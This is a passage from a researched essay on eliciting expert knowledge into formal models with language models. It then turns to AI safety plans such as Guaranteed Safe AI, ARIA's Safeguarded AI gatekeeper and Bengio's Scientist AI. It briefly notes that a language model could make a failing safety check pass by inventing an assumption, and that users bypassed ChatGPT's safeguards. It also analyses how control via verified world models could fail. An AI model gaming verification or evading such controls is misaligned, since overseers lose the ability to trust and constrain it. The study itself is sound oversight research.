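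*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to nine Bayesian networks, each for one type of attack. Each network multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage per successful attack. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, because the attacker has to complete them all. Each uncertain factor depends on the hardest task the available AI can complete in a standard test of hacking skill.

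The team chose the structure in advance with advice from cybersecurity specialists, much as engineers had done for OPAL. Nine human experts then estimated the effect of AI in one network, which modeled ransomware attacks on small companies. They discussed their disagreements and estimated again. In each round, every expert had to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and the process took weeks or months. Nathwani had given hundreds of probabilities an hour, but he was describing diseases he saw regularly, while these experts had to imagine what criminals would do with future AI.

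For the other eight networks, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

In the ransomware network, the language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Such differences grow when the network multiplies the estimates together. If one person's estimates of the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the damage per attack are each half as large as another's, the total is one-eighth as large. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much higher than the language model's, in some cases more than ten times as high.

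The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the real ones did. This may be genuine agreement, or it may be because all five were the same model with different instructions. They sometimes expected a more capable AI to help attackers less, even though the prompt said it could do everything the weaker one could. The human experts made mistakes too. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the figure without AI.

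In seven of the nine networks, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts see where they disagree. The networks' structure also leaves out how defenders would respond to better-equipped attackers, and estimating the existing numbers more carefully would not fix that.

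Nobody can yet say whether the human experts or the language model were more accurate, because no verified data connect scores on a hacking test to the success of real attacks. Controlled experiments could compare attackers with and without AI, but Murray and colleagues note that these would be expensive, impractical for studying spying by the most capable states, and limited to existing AI systems.

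## Do language models make it easier to elicit and write formal models?

Language models now do much of the work knowledge engineers used to do. They can interview an expert, draft rules or equations from the answers, and correct the draft when a checking program finds an error. This has made encoding fast and cheap, and some interviews take much less of the expert's time. Experts still have to settle what the terms mean and notice what is missing. The systems are too new for anyone to know whether their output is easy to maintain.

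Many published error rates come from language models that newer ones outperform, so they don't show the limit of what such models can do. Missing information is a more lasting problem. If a manual leaves out how long a valve takes to close, a better language model may make a better guess, but someone still has to check that guess against the actual valve.

### Draft, error message, repair

Suppose a plant engineer wants a formal model of the water tank. A language model drafts the inequality *x*ₜ₊₁ ≤ *x*ₜ + 5*u*ₜ from the manual or from the engineer's answers to questions about how the tank fills. A parser, which checks that a text obeys the grammar of the formal language, reports that the draft never defines *u*ₜ, and the language model adds a definition. A solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas, looks for a way the tank could overflow. If it finds one, the language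 model revises the draft again. The engineer then reads the result, usually in plain English, and approves or corrects it.

Most current systems use some version of this loop. *PAT-Agent* (2025) describes one in which OpenAI's o3-mini plans a formal model from a description of a system and Claude writes it. Even the strongest language model working alone produced text that failed to compile in 25 per cent of cases. With the loop, the system used error reports and counterexamples to correct its drafts until they met every stated requirement.

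Stopping there makes sense for a design, because engineers can change it to meet its requirements, but it is risky for a description of something that already exists. If the solver finds that the tank can overflow, the language model could remove the problem by adding an assumption that the valve shuts instantly. The parser and the solver would accept the assumption, and only the engineer or a test of the real valve could show that it was wrong.

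### AI interviewers

Roudiere and Lento work for a French consulting firm whose employees must write a report on each client project. After a year, the firm had received only a quarter of the 1,200 reports it expected. *From Tacit Knowledge to Structured Documents* describes ASK, an interviewing system they built to help with the reports. ASK uses three copies of Gemma 3 27B, a model small enough for a company to run on its own machines. One copy asks the questions, and another writes up the answers. The third scores the draft from 0 to 5 on each requirement in a list, then suggests what to ask next.

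Twelve employees tried it. They took 94 minutes on average, compared with four to five hours by hand, and answered about 30 questions. They found the questions relevant but sometimes repetitive, and seven of them locked the section on their tasks to make the program move on. They also had to proofread the reports, because the program occasionally invented content.

The finished reports scored 6.84 out of 10, slightly above the 6.47 average for older reports that a senior employee had rated as high quality. But Gemma 3 27B both wrote the new reports and gave these scores, and it may score its own style higher. The time savings are more convincing. A faster language model would not save much more time, since people spent 71 of the 94 minutes giving their answers and only about 13 waiting for the program.

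ASK's questions were based on the firm's existing list of what a report should contain. OPAL's forms had guided cancer specialists in the same way. Such a list helps people remember details, but it would not have uncovered the "blue widgets" that d'Agapeyeff's engineer learned about by chance, unless somebody had thought to ask about types of widget. ASK also produces an ordinary document, so all the work of writing a formal model remains.

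Roudiere and Lento summarise two other tests of AI interviewers. Korn and colleagues had GPT-4o conduct 33 simulated interviews about what a piece of software should do. With carefully refined instructions, it made mistakes about as often as trained human interviewers and captured roughly 70 per cent of the requirements. Kuks and colleagues used a chatbot based on ChatGPT-5 to interview real experts, who rated the conversations well, although the summaries had gaps and some invented content. An expert's satisfaction with an interview is therefore weak evidence that the record is complete. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) notes that AI interviewers let people answer whenever they like but may ask shallow follow-up questions and misunderstand answers.

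In a larger study, *Delegating Process Knowledge Acquisition To Domain Experts Through Large Language Models*, Schinckus, Klievtsova and colleagues (2026) ran 39 sessions with 25 people on four projects in three Belgian organisations. They wanted to let domain experts describe their business processes with a language model's help, without a process analyst leading the work. They examined the computer logs, asked the experts for feedback and had analysts evaluate the results.

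The study identified 15 challenges, including making governance clear while people shared their knowledge and keeping the level of detail uniform. For example, one clerk might describe paying an invoice as a single step while another splits it into six. An analyst who had spoken to both would probably notice the mismatch and choose one level. If each clerk talks only to a language model, somebody has to reconcile the two descriptions afterwards. The study also found that difficulties in sharing knowledge and in putting it into words depended on each other, so better interview questions alone may not be enough. The list is more informative than a satisfaction score because it covers what analysts needed from the results as well as what experts thought of the sessions.

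### A language model in place of the expert

Some researchers have tried to save even more of the experts' time by interviewing a language model instead. In *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models*, Van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach interviewed two human experts and ChatGPT v4 about Dungeons & Dragons. They then made ontologies from the interviews, using different combinations of human and AI work, and compared them with a reference ontology they had built separately.

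The interviews with ChatGPT were quicker and better structured. The ontologies people made captured more of the information, while ChatGPT's were more standardised but left a lot out. Van den Bent and colleagues concluded that a language model should replace the expert and a person should build the ontology.

The journal *Semantic Web* rejected the paper after three reviews in 2025. The reviewers objected that two experts, one subject and one language model were too few to support the conclusion. One also doubted that the comparison meant much, because the reference ontology had been a different kind of project from the start. It could answer a set of test questions, and none of the ontologies made from interviews covered any of them. Another asked how the researchers had checked ChatGPT's answers, and suggested a better experiment, which would test whether correcting the ChatGPT interview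 took a human expert less time than starting from nothing.

The choice of subject raises another serious objection. The rules of Dungeons & Dragons fill many published books, so a language model could easily have learned them, whereas no one has published a book about one factory's valves. The experiment supports using a language model as a quick source of general background, but it can't show that a model could replace a person who knows a particular place.

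### Experts as reviewers

In many newer systems, a language model makes proposals from documents and the expert accepts or rejects them. One such system, IDEA2, produces competency questions, the questions an ontology should be able to answer. Ontology engineers use them to decide what the ontology must cover. For example, if a hospital needs to know which patients have a suspected allergy, its ontology must distinguish suspected allergies from confirmed ones.

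In *IDEA2* (August 2026), Watkiss-Leek, Alharbi and colleagues tested the system on a standard format for laboratory data, whose core definition runs to about 2,500 lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the definition and proposed 103 questions. Four specialists from the consumer goods company Unilever voted on each question and could comment on it. Gemini then used the votes and comments to rewrite the rejected questions.

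| Round | Questions reviewed | Accepted | Average time per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 103 | 98 | 23 minutes |
| Second | 5 | 3 | 6 minutes |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 3 minutes |

The comments helped with unclear wording. Experts rejected "What result blueprints are defined for a technique?" but accepted a version that asked for the names of the result definitions. In a second test, on museum collections, Gemini rewrote 23 questions that people had rejected in an earlier study. Three experts accepted 16 of them straight away and six more after another round.

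Half an hour of each specialist's time is very little for a task that once took a series of meetings. But 23 minutes for 103 questions is about 14 seconds each (another figure in the paper implies 35), which leaves little time to think. The experts agreed 90 per cent of the time, but they accepted 93 per cent of the questions, and people who accepted 93 per cent at random would agree about 88 per cent of the time. On a standard measure that allows for this, their agreement was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Two measures designed for such lopsided votes gave 0.80 and 0.88. We therefore can't tell from the Unilever votes whether the experts examined each question carefully or approved anything that looked reasonable. On the museum questions, where they rejected more, the standard measure was 0.84.

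The acceptance rate also doesn't account for good questions that Gemini failed to propose. An expert can reject a bad question in seconds, but has to think about the whole subject to notice a missing one. Zhao, Hu and colleagues, in *A Survey on Interaction Design with Large Language Models*, found that current tools can produce hundreds or thousands of candidate questions but offer little help in judging whether the set is complete and relevant. Generating more candidates could make this harder. Zhao and colleagues propose arranging the questions on a map, with subtopics along one side and levels of detail along the other, so that an engineer can look for empty areas. This should reveal thin coverage of a known subtopic, but not a subtopic that nobody has listed.

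Another way to save experts' time is to direct their attention to the doubtful parts of a draft. In Silva, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Towards Human-in-the-Loop LLM-Enabled Domain Modeling*, a language model drafts a model from a text, and a separate program with fixed rules then asks the user about the most uncertain parts. This resembles TEIRESIAS, which asked physicians for one missing rule at a time. The approach depends on the system recognising where it is uncertain, and a language model may be confident that a slow valve is fast because the manual describes it that way.

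Watkiss-Leek and colleagues think that the knowledge engineer will move from interviewing experts to setting up and supervising the process, while the experts become reviewers and co-authors. The experts may also learn from this, as one Unilever specialist did about unfamiliar features of the data format. But reviewing is a separate skill, and the researchers worry that experts will tire and give worse feedback on sets of more than 100 questions. A model of a hospital would require far more questions.

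### Mathematics as the easiest case

Language models encode best when the source already defines its terms exactly. For example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a major problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that the models found the proof on 18 October and that it was encoded in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, by the next day.

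Mathematicians had long since fixed the meaning of every term in that conjecture. Lean also has a large library of formalised definitions and theorems that a new proof can build on. No such library exists for the tank, so someone has to decide which variables to include and how the valve behaves before there is anything to prove.

Even mathematical texts cause problems when they leave conditions for the reader to supply. *FARMS* (Wu, Liang and Yang, 2026) used a group of AI agents to translate 171 statements about numerical methods into Lean. The system first searched the source for the definitions and assumptions each statement relied on, then drafted the statement in Lean, checked that it compiled, and had an AI reviewer compare its meaning with the original. It accepted 157 of the 171, at an average cost of between $0.85 and $2.29 per statement, depending on the source.

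One draft compiled even though it was missing two conditions. The textbook's formula took the logarithm of a quantity that is zero in one special case. A mathematician would know that the formula doesn't apply there, because the logarithm of zero is undefined in ordinary mathematics. Lean, however, gives every expression a value and sets the logarithm of zero to 0, so the draft made a claim about a case the formula was not intended to cover. The AI reviewer detected this, and the system restored the conditions.

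In another case, the error was in the textbook. It gave a method for estimating a sum by picking one term at random, with probabilities that depend on the sizes of the terms, and claimed that no other choice of probabilities had a smaller expected squared error. The reviewer tried the sum 1 + (−1), which is 0. The textbook's method picks each term half the time and doubles it, giving 2 or −2, so the squared error is always 4. Always picking the first term gives 1, with a squared error of 1. The textbook had left out the condition that every non-zero term must have some chance of being picked. The system kept the original claim with a warning attached, but did not mark the claim as accepted.

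The costs are tiny compared with the $10,000 a page that Project Halo's chemistry cost in 2004. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a statement is shorter than a page and Project Halo's programs had to answer examination questions. Language models also did all the routine reviewing in FARMS, so 157 is the number the system accepted, and human experts might reject some of them. Even so, a drop this large makes encoding unlikely to be a bottleneck for mathematical text. The system also had a prepared library of common concepts, as the scientists in Project Halo's second phase did, so part of the organising came before the $2 translations.

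### Company policies into logic

A company's policy is harder to encode because the company usually has not defined its terms as carefully. Amazon sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that translates a policy into logical rules and tests whether a chatbot's answers follow from them. An, Bayless and colleagues explain in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* that the service has to formalise the background knowledge as well as the question, whereas research on mathematics usually takes the background as given.

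A language model translates the policy a section at a time, and the system returns any malformed rules to it for repair. Other programs merge variables that seem to mean the same thing and warn about contradictory rules. Domain experts can then read the rules in structured English, which the service produces from fixed templates so that no language model can add content that isn't in the rules. They can also try example questions, including ones a solver generates from the rules.

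An and colleagues illustrate the service by asking whether a senior with $35.40 can get into a park that normally charges $50. In the low season the price is 75 per cent of that, or $37.50. Seniors get 40 per cent off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10 per cent tax on the "final expense". Visitors can also buy credits worth $1 each for $0.60, but using them limits the discount to 25 per cent.

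Without credits, the price is $22.50 plus the $10 fee, and tax brings it to $35.75, which is too much. With credits, the price before tax is $38.125. The visitor pays $15 of this with credits that cost $9, and the other $23.125 in cash. She spends $32.125 before tax and $35.34 after it, so she can get in. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both wrongly accepted the answer that she couldn't get in, while the logical rules led to the correct answer.

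The answer also depends on how the encoder reads "final expense". If the tax applied to the full price of $38.125 instead of what the visitor had spent, the same purchase would cost her $35.94, and she would have to go home. Only the park can decide which reading is correct, though a solver can work out the consequences of either.

In a test with about 1,700 answers, three language models translated each answer independently, and the service approved it only if all three translations agreed and the rules supported it. Its "soundness" was 99.4 per cent. An and colleagues define soundness as the share of all decisions that were not wrongful approvals, so a program that rejected everything would score 100 per cent. The other figures are more useful:

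| | Amazon's service | Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging directly, with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 169 of 1,131 | 622 of 1,131 |
| Wrong answers approved | 10 of 558 | 49 of 558 |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 5.6% | 7.3% |

The service let through far fewer wrong answers, mainly because it approved very few answers at all. About one approval in 18 was still wrong. These errors could come from translating either the policy or the answer, so they don't directly measure how accurate the policy rules were.

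Acar and Goldweber's *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) starts from the fact that a language model may translate one sentence in several incompatible ways. "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated" could mean that each request needs any valid credential, that both computers must present certificates, or that they must present certificates and the request must also include a signed token or come from an approved network address. Card industry rules require proof that a request is authorised for payments, so a service that handles credit cards would need the version with the token, but the sentence alone doesn't make this clear.

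Their method does not require a perfect translation. If a company enforces a rule that is too strict, the rule may cause inconvenience but will not let a violation through. Assumptions the company relies on, including those that make up a world model, are safer when they are weaker, because they claim less. For example, a proof about the tank stays valid if the model allows the valve three minutes to close and the real valve takes two.

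A solver arranges the candidate translations from strict to loose. A language model then judges, one pair of neighbouring candidates at a time, whether the difference between them is compatible with the original sentence. On 20 statements about the security of Amazon's cloud services, for which experts decided the right answers, this method made a safe choice every time. Picking the most common translation was unsafe in five cases. When the same language model was asked about each candidate separately, it made an unsafe choice in five cases and rejected every candidate in six more.

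Twenty cases are a small sample, since a method that failed 10 per cent of the time would still pass all of them about one time in eight. On another 152 statements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices, but they inspected by hand only the cases an AI judge had flagged. Still, the comparison suggests that narrow questions help language models for the same reason they helped Nathwani, who could describe two similar diseases at a time but not all of them together.

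Better translation won't help if the formal language has no words for what the text describes. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports a system for translating requirements about the order of events, such as "the alarm must sound until someone resets it". The system compares several AI translations and uses the differences to correct them. It scored 96.4 and 100 per cent on two filtered sets of sentences, but the researchers had first removed 48 per cent of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. When they turned to driving law, the main obstacle was missing vocabulary, so the bottleneck was again in organising knowledge rather than encoding it. For example, a formula about overtaking needs a basic statement that a car is overtaking, and someone has to define when that statement is true.

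### World models with only a text to match

A planning model is a simple kind of formal world model. It lists the available actions, the conditions each one requires (its preconditions) and what each one changes (its effects). For a robot that moves between rooms, the preconditions might be that the robot is in the first room and that the two rooms connect. The effects are that the robot is in the second room and is not in the first. If the modeller leaves out the second effect, the robot will be in both rooms in the model after it moves.

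*Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 16 language models could write planning models from descriptions of 101 domains. The descriptions named the actions and explained them in general terms, but deliberately left out the preconditions and effects, so the language models had to infer them. The researchers scored the results against planning models that people had written. DeepSeek-R1 did best. Most of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistakes they examined involved leaving out necessary preconditions or effects.

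These language models are now old, and later work raised the scores even with a small one. In *Agent2World*, Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to search the web for missing background, write the planning model, and test it. The table gives the percentage of planning models that ran, and scores out of 100 for how closely their preconditions and effects matched the reference versions.

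| | Ran | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first attempt | 72.3% | 57.6 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, up to three corrections | 89.1% | 65.0 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, first attempt | 45.5% | 33.9 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini in Agent2World | 93.1% | 63.7 | 68.2 |

The loop nearly doubled GPT-4.1-mini's scores, but mostly by getting more of its models to run. The averages appear to count a model that doesn't run as zero. If so, the average precondition score among models that did run was about 75 on the first attempt (33.9 ÷ 0.455) and about 68 in Agent2World. The additional models that ran because of the loop may have been for harder domains, which would explain the fall. Either way, error messages helped much more with making models run than with making them correct.

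The scores are also limited because two people could describe the same robot with slightly different preconditions, and the benchmark would score one lower even if both versions worked. More importantly, the language models consistently did better when Text2World supplied descriptions that spelled out the preconditions and effects, and someone who knew the domain had to write those. Web searches can replace some of that knowledge for ordinary objects, but they are unlikely to reveal which doors in a particular building stick.

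Engineers who want to verify software have the same difficulty with the other programs it relies on. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes AI agents that read the documentation of those programs and write a formal description of how the programs behave. The paper does not call the result a complete verification, because nothing formally guarantees that the description is correct. Users can inspect it and report mistakes, and the agents can produce tests for it.

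### World models tested against an environment

Language models write better formal models when they can test their drafts. WorldCoder, a 2024 system by Tang, Key and Ellis, writes a Python program that predicts what each action will do. It then acts in the environment, compares the results with the predictions, and rewrites the program where they differ. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the language model builds a simulation instead of simulating the world directly. Once written, the program runs without further calls to the language model.

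People can also read and edit such a program, unlike the millions of numbers inside a neural network. According to another survey, *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), WorldCoder learned from relatively few interactions and could move to a new environment by editing its old code. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) introduced a similar method, which repeatedly generates, improves and repairs a program. The method's feedback came from tests of the code and recorded runs of the real environment, according to *ProDVI* (2026). *Code World Model* (2026) reports that researchers have more recently used coding agents to build executable models for interactive benchmarks.

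These programs can be good enough to plan with. In 2025 Lehrach and colleagues had a language model turn the written rules of board games and records of play into Python programs. A conventional search algorithm then used these programs to choose moves, and it played better than the language model did when choosing moves directly. The researchers checked each program by testing whether it predicted the outcomes of random moves.

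*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated this result on noughts and crosses and Connect Four, but found the check inadequate because a program could predict random play accurately and still be a poor guide to playing well. A rule that matters only in unusual positions hardly affects average accuracy over random moves, but a skilled opponent may aim for those positions. Safety proofs have the same weakness if the model behind them has been shown to be accurate only on ordinary days, since a capable AI system may do things that nobody did during the period the plant's records cover.

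A game's rules, unlike a hospital's, are also already complete, so a program that implements them correctly is a fully accurate model of the game. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) relies on this when it uses programs as test environments for AI agents. When the program is the environment, an agent's score can't suffer from differences between the two. A model of a real tank can still be wrong even if its code has no bugs, for example because it describes the wrong valve.

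Language models will therefore probably help experts most where the models can run cheap, harmless experiments, as in software, games and some laboratory equipment. They will probably help less with hospitals and power grids, where nobody is allowed to test every action. Old records and simulators fill part of the gap, but a simulator is itself a model that somebody had to build and check.

### Maintaining what the models write

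A language model can now change a rule in seconds. It could have drafted a week's changes to Digital's XCON in an afternoon, but the maintainers would still have had to find out how each change affected the other rules and what was new about the computers.

Some of the new tools address the first of these problems. Amazon's service warns users about contradictory rules and can rerun saved test questions after a change, which should catch some of the side effects that XCON's developers had to hunt for. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) separates a company's policy from the documents it applies to. A language model turns the policy into explicit rules and a list of small questions, such as how long a confidentiality clause lasts. For each contract, a language model answers the questions and an ordinary program applies the rules. To change the longest period it will accept, the company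 can edit one rule instead of rewriting a long prompt, which might also change how other terms are judged.

A company could also discard its old rules and have a language model translate the whole document again whenever the policy changes. This wasn't practical when encoding took months of skilled work. But the new translation may be organised differently from the old one. Van den Bent and colleagues found that ChatGPT v4 could produce different ontologies from identical instructions. Even a more consistent model would need a record of every decision experts had made about the earlier version. If the park's manager had settled what "final expense" meant by correcting a rule rather than the policy, a new translation could bring the ambiguity back.

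The evidence for easier maintenance so far is mostly about how the tools are designed. The pathology laboratories had logs of experts adding rules for eight years, and Digital's problems with XCON became serious only after several years of growth. None of these AI systems has a comparable history. With them, a small team can easily build a much larger knowledge base than it could have written by hand, but the same team may then have to keep it correct.

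## What do AI safety proposals ask experts to model?

Some researchers want to use formal world models, written with the help of language models, to limit what powerful AI systems do. A computer would have to prove from the model that an action was safe enough before the AI could take it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups several such plans into a framework called Guaranteed Safe AI. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

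They argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in a dangerous system. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They cite bridges as a more hopeful comparison. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but engineers later developed a better theory of structures, and the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent a decade. They want world models to provide a similar theory for AI.

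### What each component needs from experts

The framework has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier requires the least input from domain experts. An AI can search for the proof, and a checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm it, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. Without a proof, the verifier may still be able to put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

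The specification depends on values as well as knowledge. Dalrymple and colleagues think people should ideally decide collectively how much risk to accept, a question that technical knowledge alone can't answer. Engineers routinely write narrow specifications, such as that a robot must not hit anything. It is much harder to state formally that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because the harm may depend on many different facts about the world.

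The world model makes the heaviest demand. It has to cover every future effect of the AI system that bears on the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should if possible allow for more than could really happen. The amount of knowledge this takes varies enormously among the applications the paper suggests:

| Application | What the world model has to describe |
|---|---|
| Translating a program into another language | which inputs the program may receive, and what an attacker can do |
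| Driving a car | the car's other parts, the road, the weather, and other people's behaviour and preferences |
| Diagnosing disease | the human body, and outside causes of illness |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | how the structure of molecules relates to disease |
| Stabilising the climate | how the climate responds to different interventions |

People designed the programming languages in the first row, so exact definitions already exist for much of that environment. The diagnosis system would need far more than MYCIN's rules, because its model would have to describe how the body works, which medical researchers don't yet fully understand.

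A model of the world can still be simpler than the skill of acting in it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are less complex than a program that plays chess well. If most domains were like chess, formal world models would avoid much of the trouble that expert systems had, because the builders of those systems were trying to reproduce the experts' skill. The argument works best for domains with something like a rulebook. The laws of electricity partly serve as one for a power grid, but a hospital has no equivalent.

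### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The order doesn't reflect how hard the models are to build or how much work they require from experts.

| Level | World model | Part played by experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data and program contain hidden assumptions about the world | None |
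| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | None required |
| 2 | A machine-learned system that generates causal models with probabilities | Their existing models serve as tests |
| 3 | One or more causal models with probabilities, possibly written by AI | They audit everything |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they follow soundly from the laws of physics | They supply the physics and the facts of the particular case |
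| 5 | None; the proof holds in every possible world | None in modelling, though someone still writes the specification |

For the water tank, a level 1 model might be a neural network trained on the plant's records. At level 2, a learned system would generate many explanations of those records, and someone would check that it gave enough weight to the valve manufacturer's description. At level 3, the plant engineer would review every equation. At level 4, somebody would prove that the equations followed from the physics of water and metal. A level 5 proof could show that the controller never orders the valve open when the sensor reads more than 90 litres, but not that the floor stays dry, because in some possible worlds the valve doesn't respond to the controller.

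Level 3 is closest to traditional knowledge engineering, except that experts review a draft instead of writing it, so the approach depends on them noticing what the draft leaves out.

Hand-written models don't fit the scheme very well. Dalrymple and colleagues place them at level 4 or 5 because engineers who build a model are likely to understand its assumptions best, and they mention aircraft controllers as a success. But an equation reaches level 4 under their definition only when someone has shown that it follows from physics. The original equation for the tank was hand-written, and it was wrong about the valve.

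They doubt that people could write adequate world models by hand for an AI that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. In those cases they would have language models write the world models as programs, which might reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audited them. They consider accurate prediction one of the main challenges. A single system could also mix levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of the people around it.

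### Safeguarded AI and its tool for experts

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed an AI "gatekeeper" that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. ARIA would fund a modelling language and tools, machine learning to help people write models and train verifiable controllers, and trials in real applications such as balancing an electricity grid.

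Dalrymple wanted to answer the claim that nobody can formally specify what makes a system safe in the real world. He promised a tool that would let domain experts who were not mathematicians model their own systems. Models from different fields would work together, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change electricity demand in a grid model. AI assistants would take measurements from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, extract equations from scientific papers, and discuss parts of a model with the experts much as programmers review each other's code.

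Dalrymple asked for a meta-ontology, which is a framework for writing many different ontologies, rather than one big ontology like the one Cyc's staff wrote. His reason came from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton warns against building human ideas about the world into AI, since the world is endlessly complex. Sutton would build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". Dalrymple's examples of existing meta-ontologies were ordinary differential equations and the Semantic Web.

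With a meta-ontology, people can start modelling before they have all agreed on what the world contains, but they still have to organise each domain. An engineer who describes the tank with differential equations must decide whether to include rain as a variable, and the mathematics doesn't determine that choice. The Semantic Web is a discouraging example, since most websites never adopted it. The main reason to expect a different result is that Dalrymple was counting on AI assistants to do much of the work that website owners had been expected to do.

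He also changed the order of the work after early feedback, so that small application teams would start sooner, gathering requirements and drafting some models by hand before the software existed. The tool designers could then learn what the experts needed, which the builders of TEIRESIAS had learned too late.

### Domains "known in principle"

Dalrymple said the first applications should be in a domain that is "known in principle", meaning that scientists already have a solid informal consensus about how it works and can measure it in enough detail. The difficulty should be more like "there's just a lot of moving parts". Small differences in starting conditions should not make the predictions unreliable, and there should be an existing method to compare the new one with.

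These conditions avoid part of the old bottleneck. If the science is in textbooks, engineers don't have to extract it from one specialist who can't explain his decisions. Experts are also less likely to disagree as much as Shaw's geologists did. Good measurements can expose a false equation even if every expert has approved it. In the 1980s, British companies similarly avoided jobs whose expertise looked hard to elicit.

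The conditions help much less with organising and encoding. The chemistry in Project Halo was some of the best-established science, but was still very expensive to encode. Language models have probably removed most of that expense, but they can't always identify what an informal consensus leaves open, as the clinical guidelines showed.

A consensus about power grids in general also leaves out the facts about a particular grid. Electrical engineers agree on how current flows through a cable, but they may have to ask the local operator which cables are in the ground. Dalrymple's list of possible applications included keeping network models up to date as people install rooftop solar panels. The same kind of maintenance made XCON so expensive, although its new equipment came from Digital's designers rather than householders.

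Some other applications on the list fit the conditions less well. The course of an epidemic depends on whether people obey a lockdown, and a clinical trial depends on whether patients keep taking the drug. Scientists can't predict either as confidently as they can predict electric current.

### Why ARIA changed course

By late November 2025 ARIA had stopped the machine-learning part of the programme. It was about to choose a team for the main phase when Dalrymple told colleagues that it would probably choose nobody. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that every leading AI model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now thought that many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive without ARIA's help. The agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and its chief executive agreed.

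Dalrymple decided to broaden the modelling tools instead, so that people could also use them to check software, hardware and groups of AI agents. He favoured a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration, for the internet connections that power grids and water systems now depend on. He wanted results sooner because he expected AI to change society sooner, and information technology projects give quicker feedback than physical ones. He also thought people would need better ways to oversee AI systems that carry out long research projects by themselves.

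ARIA published a new thesis in May 2026, by which time Nora Ammann was directing the programme. Ammann confirms in *Safeguarded AI* that the agency cancelled the machine-learning strand and moved its £18 million into tools. Cybersecurity is now the first application, and the programme will finish at the end of 2027.

Ammann gives the speed of AI progress as one reason for the changes. The other is that a timely international agreement now looks less likely. Dalrymple had hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade countries to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, but the programme will now concentrate on making society more resilient.

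Neither reason is that experts had trouble building models, so the change of course is not evidence that the knowledge acquisition bottleneck stopped Safeguarded AI. It also doesn't show that the programme had overcome the bottleneck. Modelling software takes less help from outside specialists than modelling a power grid, because much of what a modeller has to know is already in the code and the design of the computer, though someone must still decide what to assume an attacker can do. Starting with software gives ARIA a better chance of an early success, but it will take longer to learn whether people who aren't mathematicians can model a grid or an epidemic.

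The early success is plausible because DARPA has already funded similar work. In its HACMS programme, researchers verified parts of the software on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and those parts withstood sustained attack by testers. The work needed for a proof had always grown too quickly with the size of the system, and Ammann expects AI to change that.

Elicitation is still a research goal of the programme. Ammann wants tools that help people state their goals and assumptions, even when that knowledge is tacit, incomplete or divided among several people. Other tools would show reviewers unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. As AI takes over the proofs, the safety of the result depends increasingly on the specification and assumptions, so people will need to examine those most carefully.

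Dalrymple's meta-ontology is still part of the plan, but Ammann expects AI agents to use it most. She describes a small human team that directs and audits the work of a much larger group of agents. In the 2024 thesis, the experts also had AI assistants, but Dalrymple put more emphasis on the experts developing models themselves.

Ammann suggests that in subjects such as economics and ecology, where the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain, it may be necessary to verify that a model is consistent instead of correct. This is a realistic aim and could make scientific models easier to criticise, but it would be too weak for a safety guarantee because a consistent model can still be false.

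### Learning the model from data

Yoshua Bengio's plan leaves most of the modelling to machine learning. In his 2024 version, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, an AI would consider many theories of how the world works and estimate how probable each one is, given the data. In 2025 Bengio and other researchers developed the idea into a proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals of its own. People could ask it how likely another AI's planned action was to cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high.

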